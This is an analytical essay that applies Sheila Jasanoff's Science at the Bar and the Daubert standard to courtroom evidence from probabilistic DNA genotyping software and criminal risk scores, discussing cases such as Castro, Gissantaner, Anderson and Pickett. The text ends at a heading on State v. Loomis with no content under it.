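# Sheila Jasanoff's Science at the Bar and Algorithmic Evidence in Court

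## What Science at the Bar argues about courts and scientific authority

Sheila Jasanoff's *Science at the Bar* (1995) examines how American courts deal with science and technology in areas such as toxic injury, genetic engineering, family law and the legal definitions of life and death. Jasanoff trained as a lawyer, created Cornell University's department of science and technology studies and later took a chair at Harvard. Her field studies how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how the results gain authority in society. Jasanoff argues throughout the book that courts help construct scientific authority rather than simply receiving finished facts from scientists, because judges, lawyers and experts together settle which claims a court will treat as reliable science.

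The rival position, which shaped the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, is that judges can screen expert evidence with science's own standards of reliability. The dispute now also covers evidence that software produces, such as estimates of how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect, scores for the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and output from artificial intelligence. Jasanoff's book has no chapter on computing, so applying it to such evidence means extending it.

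### The law on expert witnesses

Most witnesses may testify only to what they themselves saw or heard. Expert witnesses may also give opinions, under conditions set in federal courts by Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge decides whether the jury may hear the evidence (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much it counts (its weight). For most of the twentieth century, courts usually judged novel scientific evidence by the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). In that case, a federal appeals court excluded the results of an early lie detector because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a judge applying *Frye* could more or less count how many of the relevant scientists accepted a method.

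In *Daubert* the plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when their mothers took it during pregnancy. The trial judge excluded their experts under *Frye* and gave summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial, to the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held unanimously that general acceptance was no longer the sole test. Seven justices went further and told trial judges to act as gatekeepers, who must satisfy themselves that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable. They suggested four criteria, now known as the Daubert factors:

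- whether anyone can test, or has tested, the theory or technique;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

Jasanoff lists four Daubert factors, and the National Academies count a fifth, the existence of standards that control how people use the technique. The majority called the inquiry flexible and said it was not setting out a definitive checklist. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented from this part of the decision, feared that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

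Two later decisions widened the judge's task. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Court held that an appeals court may overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion. It also upheld the exclusion of experts who blamed an electrician's lung cancer on PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals. The experts relied partly on a study of infant mice that had developed a different cancer, and the justices saw an "analytical gap" between the research and the conclusion. A judge may therefore examine an expert's conclusion as well as the method. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a tyre blowout, the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to all expert testimony, including testimony based on practical experience, and let trial judges decide which factors suit each case.

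Rule 702 changed in 2000 to incorporate these decisions, and again on December 1, 2023. Daniel Capra, reporter to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes the second change in Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many judges had been treating thin data or a misapplied method as a question of how much weight the testimony deserved, and leaving it to the jury. Under the new text, the party that offers the expert must show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. An accompanying note advises judges to obtain, where possible, an estimate of a forensic method's error rate. None of this binds state courts. By an early count in Issues in Science and Technology's *Expert Testimony*, about three-quarters of the states had adopted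 the *Daubert* test, and several still use *Frye*.

### The case for the judge as gatekeeper

The gatekeeping view is that a judge can and should test the reliability of expert evidence against general criteria before a jury hears it. Its most influential defenders included Peter Huber, a lawyer at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organisation, and Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer. Huber and Foster (1997), in *Science in the Courts*, begin by presenting the judge's task as modest, since a judge can exclude testimony without declaring it false. Courts keep out hearsay because it is too unreliable to put before a jury, even though gossip often turns out to be true, and Huber and Foster would treat preliminary or unpublished science the same way. They also point out that the rules of evidence apply to every kind of case, so a lenient standard that helps someone suing a chemical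 company will also help the prosecutor in a capital trial.

Their main argument is that reliability depends on something outside the individual expert, and for this they appeal to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a hypothesis H and an observation E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

The observer's skill affects P(E | H) and P(E | not H), the probabilities of making this observation when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. It does not affect the remaining term, P(H), which is the background rate. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor recognises every real case but also diagnoses the disease in one healthy person in 100. Among 100,000 people, the doctor will make 100 correct diagnoses and 999 false ones, so about one diagnosis in eleven is correct. Huber and Foster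 apply this reasoning to birth defects. They argue that to judge the reliability of an expert who blames a drug for a child's condition, one must know how common the defect is among children whose mothers took the drug and among children whose mothers did not.

Huber and Foster think judges can carry out such checks. They concede that scientists and philosophers disagree about what "validity" means, but professional bodies publish standards for estimating error, diagnosing disease and using statistics, and "Judges can quite readily locate and enforce such standards, if they care to." In their view, juries need this help because jurors assume that the whole profession stands behind a scientist's testimony. If no other scientist has checked the witness's views, the jury has been misled, even if the witness was sincere. The simplest remedy, they argue, is for the judge to make sure that the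 expert relies on methods that have survived extensive testing.

This position is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. It requires judges only to notice when an expert has none of the kind of data the claim needs, not to know the truth about a disease or a chemical.

### Jasanoff's argument

Jasanoff argues that the science a case needs often does not exist when the case begins. *Representation and Re-Presentation in Litigation Science* (Jasanoff, 2007) lists the reasons: the question may be new, older products may have escaped regulation, the research may cost too much, or scientists may find the subject dull. Her late-1990s chapter *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* gives an example. Manufacturers had sold silicone breast implants since the early 1960s, before federal law required safety testing for such devices. In December 1991 a jury awarded $7.34 million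 to a woman who said her implants had caused a connective tissue disease. The first systematic study did not appear until June 1994, when the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women with implants to twice as many without.

A defender of judicial gatekeeping could use the same dates to argue that the 1991 jury should never have heard the claim, since the Mayo researchers later found no significant increase in connective tissue disease. A narrower version of Jasanoff's point still holds. A judge in 1991 had no settled body of research to consult, and the lawsuits were part of the reason researchers later produced one.

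Litigation also affects which questions get answered and who counts as an expert on them. Two federal judges handling implant cases each appointed a panel of neutral scientists. Robert Jones in Oregon chose his through a single intermediary, a respected biologist who was also his cousin, and the panel included a polymer chemist. Samuel Pointer in Alabama had six academics advise him on the choice, and his panel had no chemist. Part of the plaintiffs' case depended on chemistry, because they compared silicone gel with silica, a substance that can cause immune disorders in exposed workers. The choice of panel therefore determined whether that comparison would get a neutral review before any scientist had given an opinion. Jasanoff asks whether the two courts were deciding the same case.

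When the parties in a dispute attack each other's experts, they take apart expert claims and expose their assumptions and weak points. Jasanoff calls this deconstruction. In *Blum v. Merrell Dow*, another Bendectin case, the trial judge in Pennsylvania concluded from the testimony that lawyers had edited articles in a supposedly peer-reviewed journal and that the manufacturer had paid for research to use in its defence. The articles would have passed if the judge had asked only whether they had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Jasanoff similarly claims that serious flaws in early DNA typing came to light only once experts for both sides argued with each other.

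This argument draws on a principle from the sociology of science. David Bloor, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, proposed that researchers should explain successful and unsuccessful scientific claims in the same way, without assuming that they already know which claims are true. Jasanoff thinks that a trial comes close to this ideal and that a *Daubert* hearing departs from it. In the hearing, the judge examines only the challenged evidence, whereas scientists find errors by comparing rival claims.

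In *Science at the Bar*, Jasanoff presents courts as democratising agents because they let people outside a profession make its members explain how they know what they claim to know. Laboratories and agencies provide this public service less readily. Elsewhere she calls it civic education. Courts are limited in this role by an idealised picture of science as a single method that yields neutral facts. Judges who believe in it either defer to experts too readily or reject them for failing a standard that working scientists do not meet. Jasanoff (2005), in *Law's knowledge*, traces the mistake through *Daubert* and two successor cases, which in her view draw too sharp a boundary between law and science. Beyea and Berger (2001), in *Scientific Misconceptions Among Daubert Gatekeepers*, also find the decisions confused, because the justices describe science in some passages as an imperfect process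 for refining theories and in others as universal knowledge that follows from formal logic.

In the 2007 article, Jasanoff accepts that judges should be reluctant to admit evidence with no reasonable sign of reliability, and that stricter gatekeeping would be justified if it really filtered out the excesses of paid experts. But she objects that judges apply their own "junk science" about how science works, and that nobody reviews it.

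### The game of expertise

In the breast implant chapter, Jasanoff turns this account into a diagram, which she describes as a game board. The horizontal axis is experience, from personal on the left to professional on the right, where a witness speaks for a whole discipline or occupation. The vertical axis is objectivity, from subjective observation at the bottom to scientific fact at the top. Lawyers try to push their own experts up and to the right, and their opponents' experts down and to the left.

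| Place on the board | What the witness can claim | Jasanoff's example |
|---|---|---|
| Top left: personal, objective | Skilled observation, often with instruments, but no established profession behind it | *People v. Marx* (1975): dentists matched bite marks using X-rays, models and microscopes, though no science of bite-mark identification existed |
| Top right: professional, objective | Scientific method and the backing of a discipline | The position that plaintiffs' experts seek in cases about toxic exposure |
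| Bottom right: professional, less objective | The trained judgment of an occupation | The first Rodney King trial: a police expert relabelled the movements of a man whom officers were beating as "aggression" |
| Bottom left: personal, subjective | Nothing beyond what a lay witness could offer | *Christopherson v. Allied Signal*: a worker described factory fumes but did not know what chemicals were in them |

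On the board, the Daubert factors of testing and error rates belong to the vertical axis because they bear on whether a claim is scientific. Peer review and general acceptance belong to the horizontal axis because they show that a profession stands behind the witness. Jasanoff concludes that the Court offered judges two different routes to credibility, rather than simply telling them to think like scientists. Parties choose between these routes. In the Oregon case, the manufacturers' lawyers repeatedly recited the Daubert factors, while the plaintiffs' lawyer never mentioned the decision by name and asked the judge to look at the evidence as a whole.

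Jasanoff also writes that none of the factors explicitly covers the material resources scientists use to produce objective-looking results. Her list of these resources includes software and computerised databases. This is the closest she comes to discussing algorithms, but she does not develop the point in the chapter.

Jasanoff's diagram is persuasive as a description of how lawyers behave, but it is less useful for telling a judge what to do. In *Marx*, one of her own examples, the California court admired the dentists' instruments and admitted the bite-mark evidence. The diagram explains how the dentists won, but it would not have given a judge a reason to exclude their evidence. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that advised the White House, concluded that bite-mark comparison falls far short of scientific validity. A judge who had insisted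 on an error rate in 1975 would have kept the evidence out.

### Evidence and objections

Jasanoff thinks gatekeeping is less neutral than its defenders hope, because it matters who offers the expert. She thinks *Daubert* hearings are most likely to disadvantage civil plaintiffs.

Even heavy losses among plaintiffs would not show that judges had excluded good science. A plaintiff has to prove causation and usually needs an expert to do it, so losing the expert means losing the case. A defendant who loses an expert can still go to trial and argue that the plaintiff has proved nothing. The results would therefore be lopsided even if judges treated both sides' experts identically, or if plaintiffs' experts were worse on average. The data are also limited because judges do not write up every ruling. In RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001),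 Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill studied how judges and parties responded to *Daubert*. Their journal version, published under the same title (2002), describes a sample of federal district court opinions from 1980 to 1999. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, notes that studies of this type draw their inferences from published opinions.

Their study also does not cover criminal trials, where the state offers most of the forensic evidence and the problem seems to be the opposite. Capra reports in Judicature that a digest of case law he submitted to the committee showed overstatement by a forensic expert in about 25 percent of reported federal criminal cases, and that most courts had followed precedent despite critical reports from scientific bodies. Huber and Foster promised a rule that would bind prosecutors as firmly as plaintiffs. The rule may be capable of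 that, but judges have not applied it that way.

The philosopher Ian Hacking objected to Jasanoff's use of the word "deconstruct." In literary theory, deconstructing science would mean undermining its authority as such. Hacking argued that in *Science at the Bar* the word almost always means showing that a claim was wrong. One of his examples was the geneticist Richard Lewontin's criticism of early DNA evidence. Experts had calculated the chance of a coincidental match across a very large population, although many killers live near their victims, among people who may be related to one another. Lewontin had found an error in inductive logic, and Hacking saw no benefit in calling this deconstruction.

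Hacking's objection also supports the gatekeeping view. If lawyers and their experts mostly refute claims, the faults were already there, and a judge with competent advice might have found them without a trial. Jasanoff can answer that somebody still had to look for them, and that an opposing party has the motive. The DNA example supports her answer fairly well, because Bayes' theorem requires an expert to use a background rate but does not specify which population to count. Some of the challenges she records are also not refutations. In *Valentine v. Pioneer Chlor Alkali* (1996), a judge discounted an expert's published article on the ground that the average referee for a biomedical journal spends less than two hours on a paper. That lowered the article's standing but left open whether its findings were correct. Hacking's objection holds for the strongest cases in the book and rules out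 any suggestion that scientific error is only a matter of who won the argument, but it does not undermine the claim that adversaries find errors that screening misses.

American lawyers cited Jasanoff more than they followed her. *Seen but not Heard?* (Mercer, 2022) describes surveys by Mercer and Gary Edmond of how courts and legal writers used scholarship about science, which found a good deal of misuse. *The Intersection of Sociology of Scientific Knowledge (SSK) and Law*, also by Mercer, gives the example of a 1994 article that cited Jasanoff to support the idea that judges must learn "the scientific method", although she assumes there is no single method. Huber's work had far more influence. Mercer's explanations are that political lobbies promoted it and that it explained how judges could apply the criteria to particular kinds of evidence, which academic studies of science rarely did.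 Mercer belongs to Jasanoff's field and is not a neutral observer of its influence, but his second explanation is a fair criticism of the field.

The Supreme Court cited Jasanoff more carefully, but only for a minor point. In the passage of *Daubert* on peer review, Justice Blackmun cites *The Fifth Branch*, her 1990 book on scientific advisers to government agencies, to support the claim that publication does not necessarily correlate with reliability. The citation is a reason not to rely too heavily on peer review, one of the four factors. It does not commit the Court to any view of how scientific authority is constructed, and it comes shortly after the justices rely on the philosopher Karl Popper for the idea that testability distinguishes science, a view Jasanoff rejects as a general account.

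### Where the two views part

Three disagreements relevant to algorithms remain after both sides' concessions. One is whether a judge can use general criteria to find a method's faults before trial. Huber and Foster think a judge who asks for tests and error rates will usually find them. Jasanoff expects the serious faults to emerge when an opponent has the means and the incentive to look.

Jasanoff also differs from Huber and Foster over whether accuracy settles how a court may use evidence. Huber and Foster treat reliability as the main condition, although they would let a judge exclude sound science that might mislead a jury. Jasanoff asks how a court can do justice when knowledge is incomplete. Her term "serviceable truth" means knowledge that is sound enough to act on and does not sacrifice the people at risk to a demand for certainty. One can infer from her account, though the book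 does not say so, that an accurate score could fail this standard if a court used it for the wrong purpose.

The third disagreement is about who must answer for a machine's output. Rule 702 governs the testimony of expert witnesses, and Huber and Foster would be satisfied if a witness relied on a well-tested method. In Jasanoff's account, a court's trust also depends on the person, whose training, interests and honesty the other side can challenge. A program has no professional standing to lose and cannot testify. Neither *Science at the Bar* nor *Daubert* addresses whether its developer, its operator or the official who acts on its output should answer in its place.

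## Forensic software: can a judge find its faults before trial?

Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample supports the claim that a given person contributed to it. Laboratories need it because they can now build a DNA profile from a few skin cells, and a swab from a gun or a door handle often picks up cells from several people. The programs produce numerical results and their makers publish error rates, so a judge can apply the Daubert factors to them more easily than to most algorithms. If judges can screen any software effectively, they should be able to screen these programs. Jasanoff wrote about an earlier DNA technique, so any lesson for software is an inference from her work.

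### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

The laboratory first extracts the DNA, then copies and measures certain sites on it. At each site, or locus, a person normally has two variants (alleles), one from each parent. Three or more alleles at a locus therefore point to more than one person, but they may not show how many. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a ruling on such software, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit gave the example of a locus with five alleles. They could come from three people, two of whom left both alleles and the third only one, or from four people, three of whom left only one each.

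Tiny samples make the problem worse because copying DNA from only a few cells is erratic, so an allele may fail to show up or a stray one may appear. Analysts who read the results by eye became good at mixtures of two people but struggled with more. The court also cites studies suggesting that knowledge of the rest of the case affected their reading, often to the suspect's disadvantage.

The software replaces part of this judgment with a statistical model. An analyst enters the measurements and some assumptions, including the number of contributors. The program goes through possible sets of genotypes, meaning the allele pairs that the contributors might have, and works out how probable each set would make the measured result. It then compares the hypothesis that the suspect contributed (H1) with the hypothesis that an unknown, unrelated person did so instead (H2). The likelihood ratio is

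LR = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2), where P(E | H) = Σ P(E | g) × P(g | H).

Here E is the measured result and the sum runs over the genotype sets g. Under H1, every set must include the suspect's genotype. Under H2, all the genotypes come from the general population, so the program needs allele frequencies. P(E | g) depends on a model of the laboratory process, including how often alleles go missing. If the result at each of four independent loci is ten times more probable when the suspect contributed, the likelihood ratio is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000.

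This is not the probability that the suspect contributed. To get that, one also needs the odds before the DNA evidence, for the same reason that Huber and Foster's doctor needed the background rate of the disease:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

If the prior odds based on the other evidence are 1 to 100,000, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of 1/11, or about 9 percent. A juror who took "10,000 times more likely" to mean near-certainty would be badly wrong. With a ratio of 49 million, the figure in *Gissantaner*, the same prior odds become 490 to 1, a probability of 99.8 percent, so a great deal depends on whether that ratio is correct.

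A chemist can check a measured concentration against a sample of known concentration, but nobody can check a likelihood ratio this way, because it expresses uncertainty under a set of assumptions. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, the final version of a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. Different analysts may reach different values from the same evidence even when they use software, because their laboratory procedures, models and assumptions differ. The reviewers still regard probabilistic genotyping as the best available tool for interpreting DNA mixtures. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, mention a prominent 2016 case in which two leading programs produced different conclusions from one DNA sample.

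### The precedent of People v. Castro

In the late 1980s, American prosecutors introduced DNA typing in hundreds of cases and called it nearly infallible. Jasanoff argues that the enormous odds against a coincidental match hid the judgments experts made when they read the results. Some declared a match without explaining why they had ignored an extra band in one of the two patterns. Their calculations also failed to account for genetic similarity within ethnic groups, a problem similar to the one Lewontin criticised. In her account, *People v. Castro* (1989) helped expose these problems.

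Prosecutors accused the defendant of stabbing to death Vilma Ponce, who was seven months pregnant, and her two-year-old daughter. Detectives noticed what looked like blood on his watch, and he said it was his own. The company Lifecodes reported that the blood matched Ponce's, and its scientists put the odds against a coincidence at 100 million to one, according to The Scientist's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*. The pretrial hearing took 12 weeks. The expert witnesses met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement on what they saw as serious flaws in the analysis, as Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2017) recounts. Two of the prosecution's scientists then returned to the stand for the defence and testified that a key test was inconclusive.

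The ruling (*144 Misc. 2d 956*, 1989) came from a trial judge, since New York's "Supreme Court" is a trial court. The judge accepted the theory of DNA identification and found that reliable techniques existed. But he thought the *Frye* test of general acceptance was not enough for evidence this complex, so he also asked whether the laboratory had carried out the techniques properly in this case. Lifecodes had not, because it failed to run further tests to explain unexpected bands and used one rule for declaring a match and another for calculating how rare the match was. The judge therefore excluded the evidence that the blood was Ponce's but admitted the evidence that it was not Castro's, which contradicted the defendant's own explanation. Castro pleaded guilty in 1989, so no jury heard either piece of evidence. Two reports from the National Academy of Sciences followed, along with years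 of standardisation by the FBI and state laboratories.

Jasanoff uses *Castro* as an argument against *Daubert*. The case supports her view of who finds faults, since it took well-qualified opponents with access to the laboratory's films to find them. But the flaws emerged at an admissibility hearing, which is where supporters of gatekeeping say a judge should look for them. *Castro* is therefore evidence against having a judge work through a list of criteria when only one side is properly equipped, but not against scrutiny before trial. The judge remarked that the films preserved the experiments, so the other side could review them. For software, the nearest equivalent would be the input data, the settings and a working copy of the program.

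### Validation studies as litigation science

Most evidence for the reliability of genotyping software comes from validation studies, which test a program on DNA mixtures whose contributors the testers know. Developers and crime laboratories run most of these studies, largely to make the results usable in court. Whether a judge should give the studies less weight for that reason depends on how courts should treat litigation science, meaning research done to answer a question raised by a lawsuit or prosecution.

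When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that expert testimony is most persuasive when it rests on research done before the lawsuit and independently of it. Jasanoff rejects this test in her 2007 article. She points out that research outside the courts also serves financial and professional interests, and that much of what scientists publish gets only superficial review and no replication. Lawsuits have produced a good deal of what people know about the dangers of asbestos and dioxin, and forensic science as a whole exists because courts wanted it.

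In a footnote, Kozinski exempted fields closely tied to law enforcement, including DNA fingerprinting. Judges would therefore start out trusting an injured plaintiff's research less, but not a crime laboratory's. Jasanoff's argument supports neither the distrust nor the exemption. For genotyping software, it implies that a judge should not dismiss a study because the developer ran it, or treat it as neutral because a journal published it. The judge should ask which DNA mixtures the developer tested and whether anyone with an opposing interest could check the work.

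Jasanoff's alternative is for the judge to act as a referee. Before trial, the judge would get the parties to agree on what information is missing, how to obtain it, who should review it and what to do if the results are inconclusive. The judge could also divide the costs fairly. She admits this could be expensive. In a criminal case, the state would presumably have to pay for both sides, since few defendants could afford their share.

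### What the appeals courts accepted

Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so he could not lawfully possess a gun. The state police laboratory analysed DNA from the pistol with STRmix, a program from a New Zealand government institute. The program attributed 7 percent of the DNA, about eight or nine cells, to a contributor whose profile fitted Gissantaner's, and reported a likelihood ratio of 49 million.

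The trial judge heard the parties' experts, appointed two more and excluded the evidence. Her main concern was that the laboratory had not properly validated STRmix for a mixture this complex, according to Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020), which describes a brief that scholars of forensic evidence filed in the appeal.

The Sixth Circuit reversed her in March 2021. It found that scientists could test STRmix and had done so many times. In one study of DNA from 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture, the program wrongly pointed towards inclusion about 1 percent of the time, usually with a low likelihood ratio. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered the software, and more than 45 laboratories used it. People who had not helped develop it conducted at least two of the studies. The court did not require more independent studies, reasoning that anonymous reviewers examine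 a developer's work before a journal publishes it.

These are good reasons to think that STRmix seldom implicates the wrong person, but they are weaker evidence for the figure of 49 million. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024) observes that a validation study can show a low rate of false inclusions without showing whether a reported ratio is off by a factor of ten. If a model is correct, the chance that a non-contributor will get a ratio of x or more is at most 1/x. Among 300,000 non-contributors, the expected number reaching 49 million is therefore below 0.01. If the program overstated its ratios tenfold, the expected number would still be below 0.1, so a test of that size would almost certainly find nobody in either case.

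The court's reasoning about the Michigan laboratory's own tests was weaker. It noted that the laboratory had tried mixtures with even smaller contributions, such as 4 percent of the DNA, and that the FBI and other laboratories had done the same. But the Michigan data on similar mixtures omitted the likelihood ratios and false-positive rates, so the trial judge could see that the laboratory had run relevant tests but not how they had turned out. The appeals court replied that the government had offered more data, which she had declined, and that the defence could raise any remaining gaps in cross-examination. The first reply is a fair criticism of the trial judge. But the second leaves a missing error rate for the jury to consider, whereas Huber and Foster wanted judges to demand an error rate relevant to the claim.

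In *United States v. Anderson* (2026), the Third Circuit reached the same result for TrueAllele, a rival program from the Pennsylvania company Cybergenetics. A state laboratory could not tell whether DNA on a gun matched Hunter Anderson's, but TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The government presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed. The government's expert, who founded Cybergenetics, had helped write seven of those eight. He cited a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent from a study he had conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he estimated the error rate at about one in 146 trillion.

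No experiment could include enough comparisons to observe an error rate that small. The estimate must come from modelling, so it cannot independently check the model, yet the judges repeated it without objection. They also wrote that a "positive" likelihood ratio supports the hypothesis that the suspect contributed. But a ratio supports that hypothesis only if it is greater than 1, and ratios between 0 and 1 are also positive. The slip did not affect the outcome, but it is the kind of mistake Jasanoff has in mind when she doubts that judges can assess science on their own.

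The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Russell* (2024), an unpublished decision about STRmix. The trial judge had held no *Daubert* hearing, and the appeals court relied partly on a 2021 draft of the NIST review to find that the error mattered. The Third Circuit responded that the final version had dropped one of the draft's criticisms, about a lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA.

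The final version also kept Butler and colleagues' criticism that publicly available validation data still lack the detail outsiders need to judge how reliable the programs are. Several laboratories had invited the reviewers to inspect their studies privately, but the reviewers declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. They also consider it wrong to apply a general statement about reliability to a particular case. In their view, whoever assesses a result needs test data from known samples of similar complexity. Their position is much closer to the reasoning of the trial judge in *Gissantaner* than to that of the court that reversed her.

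The Sixth and Third Circuits both assume that a trial will expose any faults in the evidence the judge admits. But Anderson had pleaded guilty, keeping only the right to appeal, so no jury would hear his experts. Castro had also pleaded guilty. For such defendants, the admissibility hearing is the only contest over the evidence, so a fault that the judge leaves for cross-examination will not be tested.

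Even at trial, it may be unclear whether the witness is the analyst or the software. Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach (2023), in *Is your accuser me, or is it the software?*, interviewed DNA analysts at a large laboratory and studied admissibility hearings from 2015 to 2022. The analysts sometimes described the program as a mere tool for a decision they made themselves, which shields the software from questions, and sometimes as the indispensable basis for that decision, which shields the analyst.

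### Access to the source code

Defence lawyers have often asked to see the source code, and developers have often refused, saying it is a trade secret. The leading decision for the defence is the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors accused Pickett and another man of firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a ten-year-old girl. Samples from two guns and a ski mask were unsuitable for traditional DNA analysis, but TrueAllele linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns, the Associated Press (2021) reported.

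The appeals court ruled that an independent expert for the defence could examine TrueAllele's code before the admissibility hearing, according to Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The clinic had filed a brief supporting the defence. Ankney explains in *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code* that this right applies only when the software is novel and the defendant shows a particular need. Judge Fasciale wrote that "software is not immune from error", in a passage reproduced in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. The court did not decide whether TrueAllele had faults. Within two weeks, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

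The Third Circuit refused similar access in *Anderson*. It reasoned that the question under *Daubert* is whether the defence can test the program, and that testing does not require the code. Anderson's lawyers had received the underlying algorithm and a log of changes to the code. They also had the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele, with about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. Cybergenetics had also run the evidence through five other programs and got similar results. That agreement is reassuring about coding mistakes found only in TrueAllele, but less so about assumptions that all six programs might share.

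Developers and prosecutors say that tests on known samples reveal more than reading code does. When a defence expert in *Anderson* cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines, the company's founder answered that an error could hypothetically affect a likelihood ratio, but that extensive testing had found no case of this. In a later dispute over STRmix, New Jersey prosecutors complained that most of the defence's experts "have never even bothered to try STRmix".

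The evidence partly supports each side. One of Anderson's experts had already examined TrueAllele's code in another case, though with less access than he wanted, and he identified no specific fault that would have affected the result. STRmix's creators, however, have disclosed more than one coding error that could have affected its statistics. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* reports that the known errors would have understated the strength of a match. The same chapter describes an expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine. He counted 19,500 errors and thought that nine of them could affect a reading. The court admitted the readings because he could not say with reasonable certainty that an error had affected the case, but it ordered changes to the program.

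Abebe and colleagues accept the developers' point in part. Reading code may reveal a programming mistake, but it cannot provide an error rate. They want the defence to have a version of the program that it can run. In one TrueAllele case, the company at first offered the code only on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. Even a version that runs may be of little use without technical help, because most defence offices have no technical staff and the people who know a program best often work for its maker. Jasanoff (2006) argues more generally in *Transparency in Public Science* that "Mere disclosure is not enough" unless the information reaches people who are able and willing to criticise it. She includes scientific evidence in court, though she does not discuss source code in this connection.

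### Tests chosen by the defence

Abebe and colleagues propose a procedure they call robust adversarial testing, motivated by a weakness of average accuracy as a measure. A program could be right about 99 percent of all DNA mixtures and always wrong about the remaining 1 percent. A defendant whose sample belonged to that 1 percent would get a wrong result despite the program's high overall accuracy.

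The defence would therefore choose the tests. It would first collect available samples with known answers, for instance from published validation studies. It would then pick out groups of samples that resemble the evidence. If the evidence contains 100 picograms of DNA, one group might consist of mixtures with 95 to 105 picograms, and another of mixtures with the same number of contributors. Finally, it would choose a measure of performance, such as the rate of false inclusions, and a threshold for passing. Formally, a program A passes if check(A, Q) = Pass for every distribution Q in the family F that the defence has chosen, so a program that fails on one group does not pass, even if its average is good.

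The proposal turns the NIST reviewers' demand for comparable samples into something a lawyer could request. But because a group too small to give a confident estimate counts as a failure, a defence lawyer could defeat almost any program by defining the groups narrowly enough. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that an excessive choice of tests could rule out all statistical software, and their framework does not cover what happens when the prosecution objects. Somebody would have to decide which features of the sample matter. Jasanoff's referee could do this by having both sides settle the groups and the threshold before anyone runs the program. This combination is an inference from the two proposals.

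It would also require a defence able to use the opportunity. Gissantaner's lawyers had not complained about their access to STRmix, but by the time of the appeal they had not used it to undermine the program's general reliability. Anderson's lawyers had a working copy of TrueAllele available to them, but their case against its error rates still rested on the industry average. Neither opinion makes clear whether the lawyers lacked the money and expertise to find a fault or whether the programs had no serious faults.

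## Risk scores: does accuracy settle how a court may use them?

A risk score is a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. DNA software helps a jury decide what happened in the past, while a judge uses a risk score's prediction to decide how to treat someone. Researchers can measure how often such predictions come true, but accuracy does not settle what a judge may use the score for, and the Daubert factors do not cover that question.

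### From criminal record to score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a fairly simple example. Judges see it soon after an arrest, when they decide on bail. A philanthropic foundation, Arnold Ventures, paid scientists to develop it, and dozens of American jurisdictions now use it, as Imai, Shin and colleagues report in *Triage Score* (2026). It has nine inputs: the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that its designers calculated the weights from past cases. For each outcome, the calculation has the general form

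raw score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the defendant and each w is its weight. The PSA converts the results into a six-point score for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violence. A separate local formula then turns these into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides what level of risk calls for bail.

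COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), uses an interview and the criminal file to rate risk from one to ten. Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, but judges later began to see its scores at sentencing. The company keeps the weights a trade secret, much as developers of DNA software have done with their code.

*Daubert* rarely applies to these uses. Rule 1101 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts bail, sentencing and probation hearings from most of the evidence rules, including Rule 702, and states commonly have similar exemptions. A judge can therefore consider a score at sentencing that might not be admissible at trial. The defendant's main protection is due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

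### State v. Loomis

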